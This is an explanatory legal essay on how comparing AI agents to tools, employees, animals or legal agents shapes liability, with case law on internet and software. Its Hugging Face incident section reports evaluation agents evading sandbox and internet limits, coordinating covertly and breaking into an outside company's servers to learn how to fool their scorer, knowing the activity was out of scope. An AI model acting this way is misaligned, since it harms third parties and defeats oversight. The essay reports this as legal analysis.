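# How metaphors for AI agents shape liability, oversight and delegation rules

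## What a framing metaphor is and how the law assigns responsibility

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to plan and take actions towards a goal with limited human direction. Companies use AI agents to write software, answer customers, place orders and test computer security. When an agent causes harm, legislators and judges have to decide who pays. They made most of the available rules with people, animals and objects in mind, so they look for the familiar thing that an AI agent most resembles.

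Four recurring metaphors compare an AI agent to a tool, an employee, an animal or a legal agent, meaning a person who has agreed to act on behalf of, and under the control of, someone else (the principal). Each comparison brings its own rules about responsibility. A manufacturer is responsible for harm from a faulty tool, an employer for an employee's careless mistakes, and a keeper for harm done by a dangerous animal. A legal agent's authorised acts bind the principal.

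### Likeness, category and fiction

A framing metaphor describes a new thing in terms of a familiar one and suggests which existing rules should apply to it. An ordinary figure of speech, such as calling a slow laptop a brick, makes no suggestion about rules. But someone who calls an AI agent an employee usually has a view about who should pay for its mistakes.

In the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, senior research fellow Matthijs Maas strictly distinguishes a metaphor, which implies a comparison between unlike things, from an analogy, which states a similarity and draws a prediction or an explanation from it. He then uses the words more or less interchangeably, because cognitive science suggests that people process the two in similar ways. The difference still matters in an argument, because an analogy states its reasons, so an opponent can attack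 them, whereas a metaphor leaves them implied.

Suppose a shop uses a bot to deal with its customers, and compare three sentences about it.

"The bot is like an employee" is a framing metaphor. It becomes an analogy once the speaker adds reasons, for example that the bot follows the shop's instructions and deals with customers in the shop's name. The analogy has no legal effect by itself, though a judge may find it persuasive.

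The sentence "The bot is an employee under the Act" puts the bot into a legal category, a class such as "product" or "employee" whose membership triggers defined legal consequences. If the Act makes employers liable for their employees' wrongs and also grants employees a minimum wage and paid holidays, all of those rules apply to the bot. The bot may fall into the category through a statutory definition, which is a clause fixing what a word means in that Act, or through a judge's reading of a word that the Act left undefined.

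A legal fiction is something the law treats as true for a limited purpose, although lawmakers know it is not literally true. A legislature creates one when it writes, "The bot is deemed an employee for this section." If the section concerns harm to customers, the shop using the bot pays for the harm, but the bot does not gain an employee's right to holiday.

The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* criticizes the "Fictive Approach", under which courts and legislatures map an AI system's actions onto human actions. The paper argues that this mapping may hide significant differences between humans and AI systems, and it argues for rules that address AI systems in their own right.

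A legislature that avoids comparisons and writes a neutral-looking definition still faces part of the problem. Maas points out that courts in many jurisdictions read statutory words in their ordinary meaning, so a judge may understand "frontier AI" differently from the engineers who use the term. He also describes terms as a legal "sorter" because the name that sticks to a technology, or to the company selling it, can determine which body of regulation applies. Some comparisons become so established that people stop noticing them, and Maas calls these foundational metaphors.

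### Five stages at which metaphors act

Maas follows technologies from invention to the courtroom and identifies five stages at which a metaphor can change what happens.

A metaphor can first affect innovation, by attracting engineers and money to a technology or driving them away. After General Motors cancelled its EV1 electric car, some engineers kept working on electric vehicles through the early 2000s, and some scholars give part of the credit to the phrase "computer on wheels". In the Soviet Union, by contrast, a campaign in the early 1950s denounced cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, as a bourgeois pseudoscience, and Marxist-Leninist philosophers rejected the comparison of man with machine. Soviet scientists came to see computers as "tools to think with", and their Academy of Sciences did not recognise the label "AI" until 1987. By then the United States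 was four years into a $1 billion programme to build "machines that think". The Soviet case is limited evidence for the influence of metaphors, because the political campaign against the metaphor could have redirected research on its own.

At the second stage, the study of a technology's impacts, the description affects which scholars take part and what methods they use. For instance, lawyers who saw program code as something like legal text examined its social meaning and effects, not just its technical workings.

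The third stage is the regulatory agenda. Campaigners against blinding lasers and anti-personnel mines gained support by emphasising the injuries these weapons cause, though a similar approach has helped the campaign against "killer robots" less. Vague terms can also attract support, because people who disagree about almost everything else can still sign a statement in favour of "ethical AI".

A framing also affects policymaking by drawing attention to some problems and remedies and away from others. In early debates on nanotechnology, people carried over worries from asbestos and genetically modified organisms. The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy* singles out "product" as a comparison that AI regulators are likely to use. The word suggests that product-safety law is enough, but it may miss risks that arise while a company is still developing a system, as well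 as injuries to fundamental rights that do not look like consumer harms.

Legislation and courts are the last stage. Judges, especially in common-law countries, reason by comparing new cases with old ones. Maas gives several reasons why they would do this with new technologies in particular: people are comfortable with familiar categories, stretching an existing rule is easier than writing a new one, and an analogy lets a court decide a case without reopening disputes about first principles. Several competing analogies are usually available. International lawyers have compared autonomous weapons to ordinary weapons, combatants, child soldiers and animals used in combat, and these comparisons lead to very different conclusions about whether the weapons are lawful.

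Most of this evidence is single cases that Maas chose to illustrate a mechanism. They make it plausible that metaphors matter at each stage, but they don't show how much.

Maas's review lists 55 comparisons, among them "tool", "animal" and "agent", without ranking them. In his view, a metaphor cannot strictly be wrong, only more or less suitable for some purpose or set of values. An engineer looking for the cause of a fault may do well to think of the system as a tool, while a manager deciding how closely to watch it may learn more from comparing it to staff. But Maas also recognises that a comparison can miss a key trait of the technology or attribute to it traits that it does not have. Anyone can check those implied claims against the facts, even if the metaphor itself is neither true nor false.

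### Four kinds of liability

Tort law, the law of civil wrongs, provides several grounds for making someone pay compensation for an injury. Suppose a courier firm's van knocks down a cyclist.

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The cyclist must show that the driver owed her a duty of care, that he fell below the standard of a reasonable driver, and that this caused her injury. Much depends on what a reasonable person would have foreseen. The firm can be negligent in its own right, for instance if it sent the van out knowing the brakes were worn.

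Strict liability is liability for harm without proof of carelessness, and it applies only to particular activities and things. In the English case Rylands v Fletcher (1868), a mill owner had contractors build a reservoir on his land, and the water burst through old mine workings and flooded a neighbour's mine. The House of Lords made the mill owner pay although he had not been careless himself. Under strict liability, the claimant must still prove that the activity or thing caused the harm.

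Vicarious liability makes one party liable for a wrong committed by another. If a courier firm's driver carelessly hits a cyclist while making deliveries, the firm must pay, however well it chose, trained and supervised him. But the firm is vicariously liable only if the driver did something wrong. *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* presses this point against scholars who want to apply the employer's rule (American lawyers call it respondeat superior) to AI agents. The rule requires that the employee has committed a tort, and it is far from obvious that software can commit one.

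Product liability makes manufacturers and sellers pay for harm caused by a defective product. If the van's brakes failed because of a factory fault, the cyclist can sue the manufacturer. The central issue is the product's condition, so she often doesn't have to show who at the factory made the mistake. A malfunction doctrine can also let a jury infer a defect from the way the product failed.

Ramakrishnan, writing in the Yale Journal on Regulation, wants courts to apply a similar doctrine to negligence. If an AI model behaves in a way closely analogous to a crime or an intentional tort, the claimant should be able to reach the jury without further evidence that the company was careless. Ramakrishnan would also extend the duty of care to economic and emotional injury when a model's behaviour resembles serious human wrongdoing. That would matter a good deal for computer intrusions, which seldom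 cause physical injury.

Legal scholars disagree about whether existing doctrines can handle AI agents. According to Herbosch (2025) in *Liability for AI Agents*, many think they can't, because opaque and unpredictable models upset the usual ideas of causation. Herbosch calls that position technological exceptionalism and uses economics to ask which liability rules would benefit society most. The answer has to cover both the developer who builds the AI system and the deployer who puts it to use.

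All four kinds of liability apply after harm has occurred, while rules on oversight and delegation apply before it. Oversight means how people monitor, approve, correct or stop an AI agent's actions. An oversight rule may require a company to keep logs, have a person approve each payment, or maintain a way to shut the system down. Delegation means giving another person or system a task and the authority to carry it out. Delegation rules determine which tasks a person may hand over, how far the authority extends, and who bears the consequences. These rules can also affect liability, because if a company skipped a required check and harm followed, the claimant has a good argument that the company was negligent.

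### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an online platform where developers share AI models and datasets. According to *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, it was the first confirmed case made public in which AI models carried out a whole break-in by themselves against an outside organisation that had no part in their work.

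At the time, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a cybersecurity evaluation in which a model must attack a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company used fewer safeguards than it applies to its public products because it wanted to learn what the models could do. It intended the agents to work alone and without internet access, but they got around both restrictions.

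The agents began exchanging messages on 8 July and turned to Hugging Face on 10 July. The main intrusion happened over the weekend of 11 and 12 July, and activity dropped sharply late on 13 July. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI connected it with its own evaluation on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

The best source on the number of agents and their motives is an outside investigation by two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents left more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of these agents took part in the attack. The total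 number of agents OpenAI launched is less clear. The investigators report tens of thousands, while METR's president, Chris Painter, told a Senate subcommittee there were about 10,000 (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

Most of what is known about the agents' access comes from the two companies. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with public models. The company later said that five customer datasets were accessed, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI says its agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, took full control of one, and obtained credentials for the company's messaging platform. Some agents also copied private evaluation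 data into a public dataset. In a separate episode that lasted until 19 July, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

In July, Fortune (2026) attributed the attack to the agents' wish to get the solutions to their test, and suggested that the models may not have regarded what they were doing as cheating. It also quoted a Hugging Face employee, Adrien Carreira, who concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The investigators, who had access to the agents' transcripts, reached a different view in August. Many agents had tasks that could not be solved honestly, and had already worked out how to produce the required answers by cheating. They believed that the automated scorer would also check their method. The agents seemed to attack mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it, and less to steal answer keys. Wijk and colleagues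 also report that agents recognised in their written reasoning that the activity was out of scope and unethical, but joined in anyway. The attack was pointless because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check the method.

The three researchers had only six days at OpenAI. The company could redact non-public information, but the researchers say they disclosed any redaction that was important to their conclusions. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary under the same title, lists what they did not examine, including the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the extent of the security compromise. The investigation therefore provides no independent finding on whether OpenAI supervised its agents properly.

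OpenAI does acknowledge that one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, and that the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not recognize the significance of this. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the company's technical report more bluntly, as a record of several warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. California's attorney general goes further, alleging in a civil suit that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards and misled the public. OpenAI responded, as quoted in Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified.

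### What each framing has to answer

However these AI agents are described, the law has to determine who pays when they cause harm. In this incident, OpenAI was both developer and deployer, so liability does not have to be divided between two companies in those roles. But a court might leave Hugging Face to bear some of the loss because its own systems had weaknesses, which it has since repaired.

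The next question is what standard of fault applies. UK Human Rights Blog's *Leaky sandboxes and bursting reservoirs* (2026) works through it as if both companies were English. It starts with negligence and accepts that OpenAI may not have been negligent, depending on how a court sees the flaw in OpenAI's own software. It then returns to Rylands and considers whether the owner of an AI agent must be able to foresee only the type of harm, here an intrusion into someone else's computers, or also the mechanism that caused it. A company that tests its models' ability to break into software would struggle to call an intrusion unimaginable, but it could say more convincingly that nobody expected hundreds of agents to organise one together.

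A framing must also imply some level of supervision. The owner of a drill does not watch it overnight, but an employer with 700 new recruits in the building would normally have someone on duty. OpenAI had monitoring, but the alert that led it to the agents came on 19 July, about a week after the main attack, and concerned OpenAI's own systems.

Authority to delegate is the hardest of these matters to establish. OpenAI gave its agents a task inside a test and says "no human directed" the dangerous actions that followed. The agents also assigned work to each other. Wijk and colleagues estimate that one agent issued about a tenth of all assignments on the message board during its active periods. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to it. If an AI agent counts as a tool, none of this was delegation in the legal sense, and OpenAI lost control of its equipment.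 If it counts as an employee or a legal agent, someone has to determine what it was authorised to do and whether it could pass any of that authority on.

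## How metaphors shaped internet and software law

Judges and legislators have dealt with online services since the early 1990s and with software copyright since around 1980, so we can see what became of the early metaphors. Three were especially influential. Lawyers compared a website to a place its owner can close to intruders, an online service to a publisher or a newsstand, and a computer program to a literary work.

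A metaphor that appears in a judgment may not have affected the result, because judges also use metaphors to explain decisions they reached for other reasons. A rough check is to remove the metaphor and see whether the remaining reasons still support the rule. If they do, the metaphor probably only helped to explain the rule.

### The website as a place

English speakers describe the internet as a place when they talk about visiting a site, entering a chat room or navigating "cyberspace". This metaphor has legal consequences because the common law protects land more strongly than movable objects. A landowner can sue anyone who enters without permission, even if the intruder does no damage, and can usually get an injunction ordering the intruder to stay away. The owner of a movable object has a weaker claim, called trespass to chattels, which requires some harm to the object or to the owner's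 use of it. A server is a movable object, so its owner has a much stronger claim if a judge thinks of the website as land.

In *eBay, Inc. v. Bidder's Edge, Inc.* (2000), a federal district court in California had to decide how far the weaker claim extended. Bidder's Edge let shoppers compare listings from more than a hundred auction sites, and about 69% of the items in its database came from eBay. Its software sent eBay's servers roughly 100,000 requests a day. When the two companies could not agree on a licence, eBay blocked 169 internet addresses it associated with Bidder's Edge. Bidder's Edge got around the blocks by routing its requests through other people's computers.

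The requests placed little burden on eBay. By its own estimate, they made up at most 1.53% of those it received, and it could not point to any breakdown or extra expense they had caused. eBay asked the court to imagine a competitor sending an army of 100,000 robots into a store every day to check prices. Judge Ronald Whyte called this analogy "graphic" but inappropriate, since a server, unlike a store, is not land. For the comparison to be accurate, the robots would also have to make up fewer than two in every hundred customers, and the other customers would neither see them nor be disturbed by them.

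Two pages later, Whyte himself used a building as a metaphor. California law clearly allowed injunctions against a continuing trespass to land, but very little authority supported one against a continuing trespass to chattels. He reasoned that a "brick and mortar auction house with limited seating capacity" could keep its seats for bidders and turn away robots that were not there to bid. A continuing intrusion into a computer system, he added, could be "more akin to the traditional notion of a trespass to real property". He ordered Bidder's Edge to stop using automated programs to copy eBay's auction database without written permission.

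Much of the judgment still stands without the auction house comparison. Whyte held that eBay's servers were private property, that Bidder's Edge was using part of their capacity after eBay had told it to stop, and that other companies would do the same if he refused the order, until the site slowed down or failed. These reasons support the claim for trespass to chattels, but they give less support to the order, since Whyte had no evidence of serious harm so far and little precedent to follow. The place metaphor therefore helped to produce a broad right to exclude, although it did not create the claim. No appeal court reviewed the decision, because Bidder's Edge closed in 2001 and settled.

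Three years after the eBay decision, the California Supreme Court limited that right in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003). Ken Hamidi, a former Intel employee, had sent six e-mails criticising the company to as many as 35,000 of its staff. Intel tried to block the messages, then sued for trespass to chattels and won in two lower courts. The state supreme court reversed those rulings by four votes to three. The majority said e-mail had no special immunity from trespass claims. Intel lost because the tort requires an injury to the plaintiff's property or to a legal interest in it, and the messages had not damaged or slowed its computers.

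The law professor Richard Epstein, writing on behalf of industry groups that supported Intel, urged the court to make servers as inviolable as land. The majority answered that "metaphor is a two-edged sword". People also call the internet "the Net", which suggests a fisherman's equipment. Land law would not have saved Intel's claim anyway, because in California an intangible intrusion, such as an electromagnetic wave, is a trespass to land only if it causes physical damage.

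The court did not condemn the eBay injunction, which it could explain by the threat that many crawlers together posed to eBay's system. But it rejected any reading of that case under which merely using someone's server is enough for liability. After *Hamidi*, a website owner in California who sues for trespass to chattels has to show actual or threatened harm, and comparing the server to land can no longer replace that proof. FindLaw's commentary notes that the ruling may not protect someone who misuses a computer system, because Hamidi had used the e-mail system for its intended purpose.

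Scholars disagree about how much the metaphor was to blame for decisions like Whyte's. Dan Hunter, in *Cyberspace as Place and the Tragedy of the Digital Anticommons* (2003), assigned it much of the blame. He drew on cognitive science to argue that people think of the internet as a place without choosing to, and that judges who think this way begin to see private plots with boundaries. If every website owner can exclude whomever it likes, anyone building a search engine or a price-comparison service needs permission from thousands of owners. Economists call this an anticommons, a resource that goes underused because too many people can veto its use.

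Mark Lemley shared the worry about the results, but in *Place and Cyberspace* (2003) he put more of the blame on careless reasoning. He argued that nobody is really "in" cyberspace, since people sit at computers that exchange data, and that judges can notice the difference. Even a judge who accepts the metaphor should remember that a place need not be private land, that the physical world contains streets, parks and shops open to the public, and that landowners' rights have limits.

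The two California cases fit Lemley's account slightly better. Whyte clearly explained what was wrong with the robot army analogy, and the *Hamidi* majority examined the place metaphor and declined to follow it. Hunter can reply that Whyte returned to a building analogy almost at once, as one would expect if the habit is hard to break. Judicial opinions can't settle the matter because they record the reasons judges gave, not how the judges came to think of those reasons.

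In criminal law, a 1984 House of Representatives report on the first federal computer-crime law likened unauthorised access to breaking and entering. The current Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes anyone who accesses a computer "without authorization" or who "exceeds authorized access". For decades it was unclear whether the second phrase covered employees who were allowed to use a computer but used it for a forbidden purpose.

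Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a licence plate in a police database on his patrol-car computer, in what turned out to be an FBI sting. He was entitled to use the database for police work, but department policy forbade personal use. In June 2021 the US Supreme Court decided by six votes to three that he had not exceeded his authorised access. According to the holding, as SCOTUSblog's *Van Buren v. United States* records it, a person exceeds authorised access by obtaining information from areas of a computer, such as files, folders or databases, that are off-limits to them, and not merely by using the computer with a bad motive.

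Justice Amy Coney Barrett's majority opinion describes this as a "gates-up-or-down inquiry", in which the gate to a system, or to part of one, is either open to a person or closed. The image probably didn't produce the result, because the Court relied mainly on the text of the statutory definition, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine explained in *SCOTUS Limits Reach of Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* (2021). The Court then used the image to show that this reading made the two phrases of the statute consistent. The majority also reasoned that if every breach of a computer-use policy were a crime, "millions of otherwise law-abiding citizens" would be criminals, as quoted in Akin Gump's *Landmark Supreme Court Decision on Federal Anti-Hacking Law*.

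Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting, also argued from property but reached the opposite conclusion. He observed that a valet may take a customer's car to park it but not for a joyride. Permission to use property is normally limited to a purpose, and on that view Van Buren had exceeded his permission. The majority and the dissent both compared a computer to something a person can own, and the outcome depended on whether they compared it to a gate or a car.

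The opinion does not explain what counts as a gate. A password clearly does, but a clause in the terms of service might not. Orin Kerr, a law professor whose work Barrett cited five times, had urged the Court to require a technological barrier, but ABA Journal's *Supreme Court takes a byte out of computer crime law* notes that she left the question undecided. The digital-rights group EFF found the footnote reserving the question "a bit odd", because most of the opinion seems to point towards technological limits.

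Lower courts soon used the gate metaphor to decide cases. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), hiQ had used automated software to copy public LinkedIn profiles. The federal appeals court for California and neighbouring states reasoned that a publicly available web page has no gate to raise or lower, so hiQ had probably not accessed it "without authorization". The court also said that companies in LinkedIn's position might still sue for trespass to chattels. hiQ later lost because it had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. What counts as a gate is still unsettled for AI agents, for example in Amazon's suit against Perplexity over an agent that shops with a customer's own login.

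### The online service as publisher, newsstand or carrier

Defamation law, which covers false statements that damage a reputation, already had separate rules for different kinds of business when online services appeared. A newspaper is a publisher, responsible for what it prints much as the writer is. Bookshops, libraries and newsstands are distributors, liable only if they knew or had reason to know about the defamatory statement. A telephone company is a carrier and is generally not liable for what callers say. The first important cases about online services centred on the distributor category, although Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, explains the history as a contest between carriers and publishers.

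*Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991) concerned Rumorville, a daily newsletter about journalism that subscribers could read through the online service CompuServe. A separate company wrote it, and another contractor managed the forum where it appeared. The makers of a competing product, Skuttlebut, sued CompuServe over statements in Rumorville. A federal court in New York described CompuServe as "in essence an electronic, for-profit library" and reasoned that it had no more editorial control over the newsletter than a bookshop or newsstand would. The court therefore applied the distributor's standard, and CompuServe won without a trial because it neither knew nor had reason to know of the statements.

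Four years later, a New York state court reached the opposite result for a rival service. An anonymous user of Prodigy's "Money Talk" bulletin board had accused Stratton Oakmont, a securities firm, of fraud over a share offering. Prodigy, unlike CompuServe, advertised itself as a family service. It had content guidelines, software that screened for offensive words, and volunteer board leaders who could delete messages, and it had compared its practice to that of a responsible newspaper. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), Justice Stuart Ain held that these controls made Prodigy a publisher. Its decision to exercise editorial control, Ain wrote, "has opened it up to a greater liability than CompuServe".

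In these two cases the comparison produced the rule. The courts chose among existing categories, each with its own standard of liability, and that choice left little else to decide. Ain did not find that anyone at Prodigy had known about the message, so his ruling rested entirely on the comparison to a newspaper.

The comparison also discouraged moderation, because a service that deleted some bad material became responsible for everything it missed, while one that deleted nothing was safer. Prodigy received about 60,000 messages a day and could not read them all before they appeared, as a newspaper editor can with letters. Representatives Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden proposed a bill to remove this penalty, and the House adopted it by 420 votes to 4. It became Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. The conference report states that one purpose of the section was to overrule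 *Stratton Oakmont*.

The central sentence, which Schneier quotes, forbids courts to treat a service as "the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. A companion provision protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith. Congress overrode the result of the publisher analogy but wrote the word "publisher" into the statute, so the courts had to decide what the word covered.

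Courts read Section 230 broadly. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), an unknown person had posted advertisements for T-shirts that joked about the Oklahoma City bombing and listed Kenneth Zeran's telephone number. Zeran had notified America Online, and he argued that Section 230 removed only a publisher's liability, so a distributor that had received notice could still be sued. The appeals court held that defamation law treats distributors as a kind of publisher, so the statute protected them too. The bookshop rule that had governed CompuServe disappeared from most American cases about users' posts, although Congress had not mentioned it in the statute.

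Courts kept using the publisher comparison for other purposes. According to the Institute for Law & AI's review of metaphors, American courts in the mid-2000s compared search engines to newspaper editorials in censorship cases. A company had good reason to encourage the comparison when it wanted constitutional protection for its choices, but would resist it when someone sued over a defamatory post. Schneier accuses internet companies of trying to "play both ends" in this way.

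That strategy ran into difficulty in 2024. In *Moody v. NetChoice*, the Supreme Court indicated that a platform engages in protected expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts. A few weeks later, a federal appeals court used this reasoning against the platform in *Anderson v. TikTok*, a case about a ten-year-old girl who died after attempting a dangerous challenge that TikTok's algorithm recommended to her. The court held that if the selection of videos was TikTok's own expression, it was not information from "another" provider, and Section 230 did not protect it.

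Text written by a chatbot raises the same issue more sharply, since no outside user writes it. Maas describes two readings in the institute's review. If courts compare a chatbot to a search engine, it may have some protection under Section 230. If they consider its output too new and creative for that, its provider is responsible for it. German law has no Section 230 but draws a similar distinction, and German judges chose between these readings in 2026.

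### Google's AI summaries in the Munich court

German law distinguishes a direct "Störer" (interferer), who causes an infringement through his own conduct, from an indirect one, who contributes to someone else's. The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, had treated search engines as indirect interferers. They did not have to check the pages they listed and became liable only after receiving notice of an obvious violation.

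Two related Munich publishers asked the Munich Regional Court I (LG München I, 2026) for an order against Google over its AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above its search results. In January 2026, someone had searched for one of the publishers' trading names with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The summary began with "Yes" and described subscription traps, changes of company name and unjustified invoices. It wrongly connected the publishers with dubious businesses. The first source it cited was a law firm's article that did not mention the publishers.

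Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information and that users could follow the links to check it. In a judgment dated 28 May 2026, the court held that the summaries were Google's own statements and that Google was a direct interferer. It noted that the software answered the question "in its own words and according to its own structure", as translated in Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026). The court gave more weight to the fact that the summary contained claims found in none of the linked pages.

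Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, sums up the distinction as authorship rather than retrieval. But the court did not rest its decision on a likeness between Google and an author. It went through the reasons for treating search engines leniently and found that they did not apply:

- A search engine has no contact with the people who write the pages it lists and cannot easily verify their claims. Google can compare its own summary with the pages that the summary draws on.
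- People need search engines to find anything on the internet. They do not need AI summaries, because the ordinary list of links already makes the mass of data usable.
- A person whom a web page defames can sue whoever wrote the page. If the false claim appears only in the summary, there is nobody else to sue.

The court added that Google alone controls the system and its algorithms. These reasons would support the result even if nobody had described the summary as Google's own words, so the authorship comparison is better understood as a label for the conclusion. A comparison with newspapers played a smaller role. German courts protect people against false front-page headlines even when the article inside corrects them, because some readers never read the article. The Munich court applied the same reasoning to users who read the summary without clicking the links.

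The court applied the comparison with an author only partly. When it weighed the publishers' reputation against Google's freedom of expression, it gave Google's side less weight because the opinion in the summary came from an algorithm and did not express anyone's conviction. The text was therefore Google's own statement for the purpose of liability but counted for less as an exercise of free speech. Treating the text as Google's own for this limited purpose resembles a legal fiction, although the court presented it as ordinary attribution.

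An interim injunction from a regional court is too limited to support Vetrugno's conclusion that any company which puts a generative system between itself and the public is now responsible for the system's output. The judges did not decide whether Google must check a summary before anyone complains, because the publishers had complained and Google had not compared the text with its sources. Connor (2026), in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*, reports that Google planned to appeal and that the ruling was not final.

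Other German courts have moved in the same direction, though on different legal grounds. Vetrugno lists a Hamburg decision about a chatbot's fabrication, a Frankfurt decision that accepted such liability in principle under competition law, and a decision by the higher regional court in Hamm based on unfair competition. The Hamm court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, which could settle the question nationwide.

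### The program as a literary work

Software was hard to classify well before the web. A program is a written text, but it also makes a machine do something. Copyright protects texts for decades without any examination of their merit. Patents protect useful inventions for a shorter time, and only after an official has checked whether they are new. In the 1970s the US Supreme Court made software patents hard to get, so companies that wanted protection had good reason to emphasise that programs are texts.

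In 1978, a commission set up by Congress, the National Commission on New Technological Uses of Copyrighted Works, recommended that copyright protect computer programs. It argued mainly that programs cost a great deal to develop and very little to copy, so too few people would write them without protection. The novelist John Hersey, one of the commissioners, dissented. He argued that a finished program is a mechanical device that controls a machine, whereas a book communicates with a human reader.

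Congress followed the majority in 1980. It defined a computer program as "a set of statements or instructions" used in a computer "to bring about a certain result", and allowed the owner of a copy to make the further copies needed to run it. The amendment did not call programs literary works, but they qualify under the Copyright Act of 1976, whose definition covers anything expressed in words, numbers or other symbols, whatever object it is stored on. The comparison with literature supported a policy that the commission wanted on economic grounds. It had no bearing on other questions, such as whether software is a "product" in product liability law.

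Once programs were in the same legal category as novels and plays, however, the same rules applied to them. *Whelan v. Jaslow* (1986) involved a program for running dental laboratories. Rand Jaslow, whose laboratory had been its first user, produced a competing version in a different programming language for a different type of computer, without copying the code line by line. The federal appeals court in Philadelphia reasoned that taking the plot of a play or book can infringe its copyright, even if none of the original words remain. By analogy, a programmer could infringe by taking a program's structure, sequence and organisation.

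Copyright protects the expression of an idea but not the idea itself, so the court had to separate the two. It decided that a program's purpose was its idea and that everything not necessary to that purpose was expression. The idea in this case was the efficient running of a dental laboratory. Such a program can be organised in many ways, so nearly all of its structure was protected. The court also wanted to reward the costly work of design, but its rule came from the literary metaphor, because an incentive argument alone would not have shown where protection should stop.

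Courts saw the problem with the rule as they looked more closely at how programs work. A program contains many smaller ideas, and its structure often depends on the hardware or on the need to communicate with other software, constraints that novelists rarely face.

In *Computer Associates v. Altai* (1992), a second appeals court revisited the question. A programmer who had moved from Computer Associates to Altai had copied about 30% of a new Altai program from his former employer's code. When Altai's managers found out, they had programmers who had not seen that code rewrite the copied parts. Altai accepted liability for the first version, and the appeal concerned the rewritten one.

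The court in New York criticised the *Whelan* test for assuming that a program has only one idea, and replaced it with a three-step test. A judge first divides the program into levels of abstraction, from its overall purpose down to individual instructions. At each level, the judge filters out whatever copyright does not protect: ideas, elements dictated by efficiency or by outside requirements such as compatibility, and material in the public domain. The judge then compares only what is left with the other program. The court found that Altai's rewritten version did not infringe.

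The *Altai* court described earlier decisions as an "attempt to fit the proverbial square peg in a round hole", but it still relied on literary doctrine. The first step of its test came from a 1930 judgment by Learned Hand about a play and a film, which explained how a plot can be restated more and more generally until only an unprotected idea remains. The court used literary copyright to restrict the protection that *Whelan* had drawn from it, and other appeals courts widely adopted this approach.

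Judges could still compare software to literature. When Google built its Android operating system for phones, it copied about 11,500 lines of "declaring code" from Java, a programming platform that Oracle later acquired. Each line names a ready-made task and tells the computer where to find it. Reusing these lines let programmers who already knew Java write for Android without learning a new set of commands. The trial judge held in 2012 that this system of names and groupings was a method of operation, which copyright does not cover. A specialised appeals court reversed his ruling in 2014. It said that the opening of Dickens's *A Tale of Two Cities* is also just a string of short phrases, and that nobody would deny it protection for that reason.

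In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), the US Supreme Court ruled for Google by six votes to two. It assumed, without deciding, that the code was protected by copyright and held that Google's copying was fair use, an exception that allows some copying without permission. Justice Stephen Breyer wrote for the Court that programs differ from books and films because they almost always serve functional purposes. He drew his comparisons from machines and filing systems, including a robot that fetches a recipe from a particular drawer and gives it to a cook. He likened the declaring code that Google copied to the labels on the drawers and said its value came largely from the time programmers had spent learning it.

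Thomas dissented here too, joined by Justice Samuel Alito. He argued that Congress had decided to protect programs and that its definition covered declaring code as well as the code that performs the tasks. In his view, the majority had in effect removed that protection because it disliked the consequences. As his objection indicates, the literary category differs from the place metaphor because it is in a statute. California's judges could drop the comparison with land because judges had introduced it. The Supreme Court could reduce the literary category's practical effect, but only Congress could take programs out of it.

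## AI as a tool or product

People who describe an AI agent as a tool see it as equipment with no will of its own, however complicated the software is. They treat whatever it does as the act of the person who used it or made it, just as they would hold the carpenter or the manufacturer responsible if a nail from a nail gun hit a passer-by.

The law applies one rule to a tool's user and another to its maker. When a nail gun injures a passer-by, the carpenter is liable if he fired it carelessly, and the manufacturer is liable if it went off by itself because of a badly designed trigger. The passer-by may recover nothing from either if the carpenter followed the manual and the gun worked as its maker intended. This is more likely to happen with an AI agent, because the developer and the deployer each control part of its behaviour and neither can fully predict it.

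### The user of the instrument

Courts held companies responsible for what their computers did long before AI agents existed. In *State Farm v. Bockhorst* (1972), an insurer's computer had reinstated a driver's lapsed policy so that it covered an accident he had already had. The insurer blamed the computer, but a federal appeals court held the insurer to the policy. The court reasoned that a computer only follows its programmers' directions, and that people are at fault if it doesn't think like a person.

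That reasoning suits conventional software better than AI. Herbosch compares a conventional program to a vending machine, whose designer decides in advance what each button does. A spam filter trained on examples derives its sorting rules from those examples. A court can still look for a human mistake in choosing the examples or deciding to use the filter, but nobody wrote the instruction that sent a particular message to the wrong folder.

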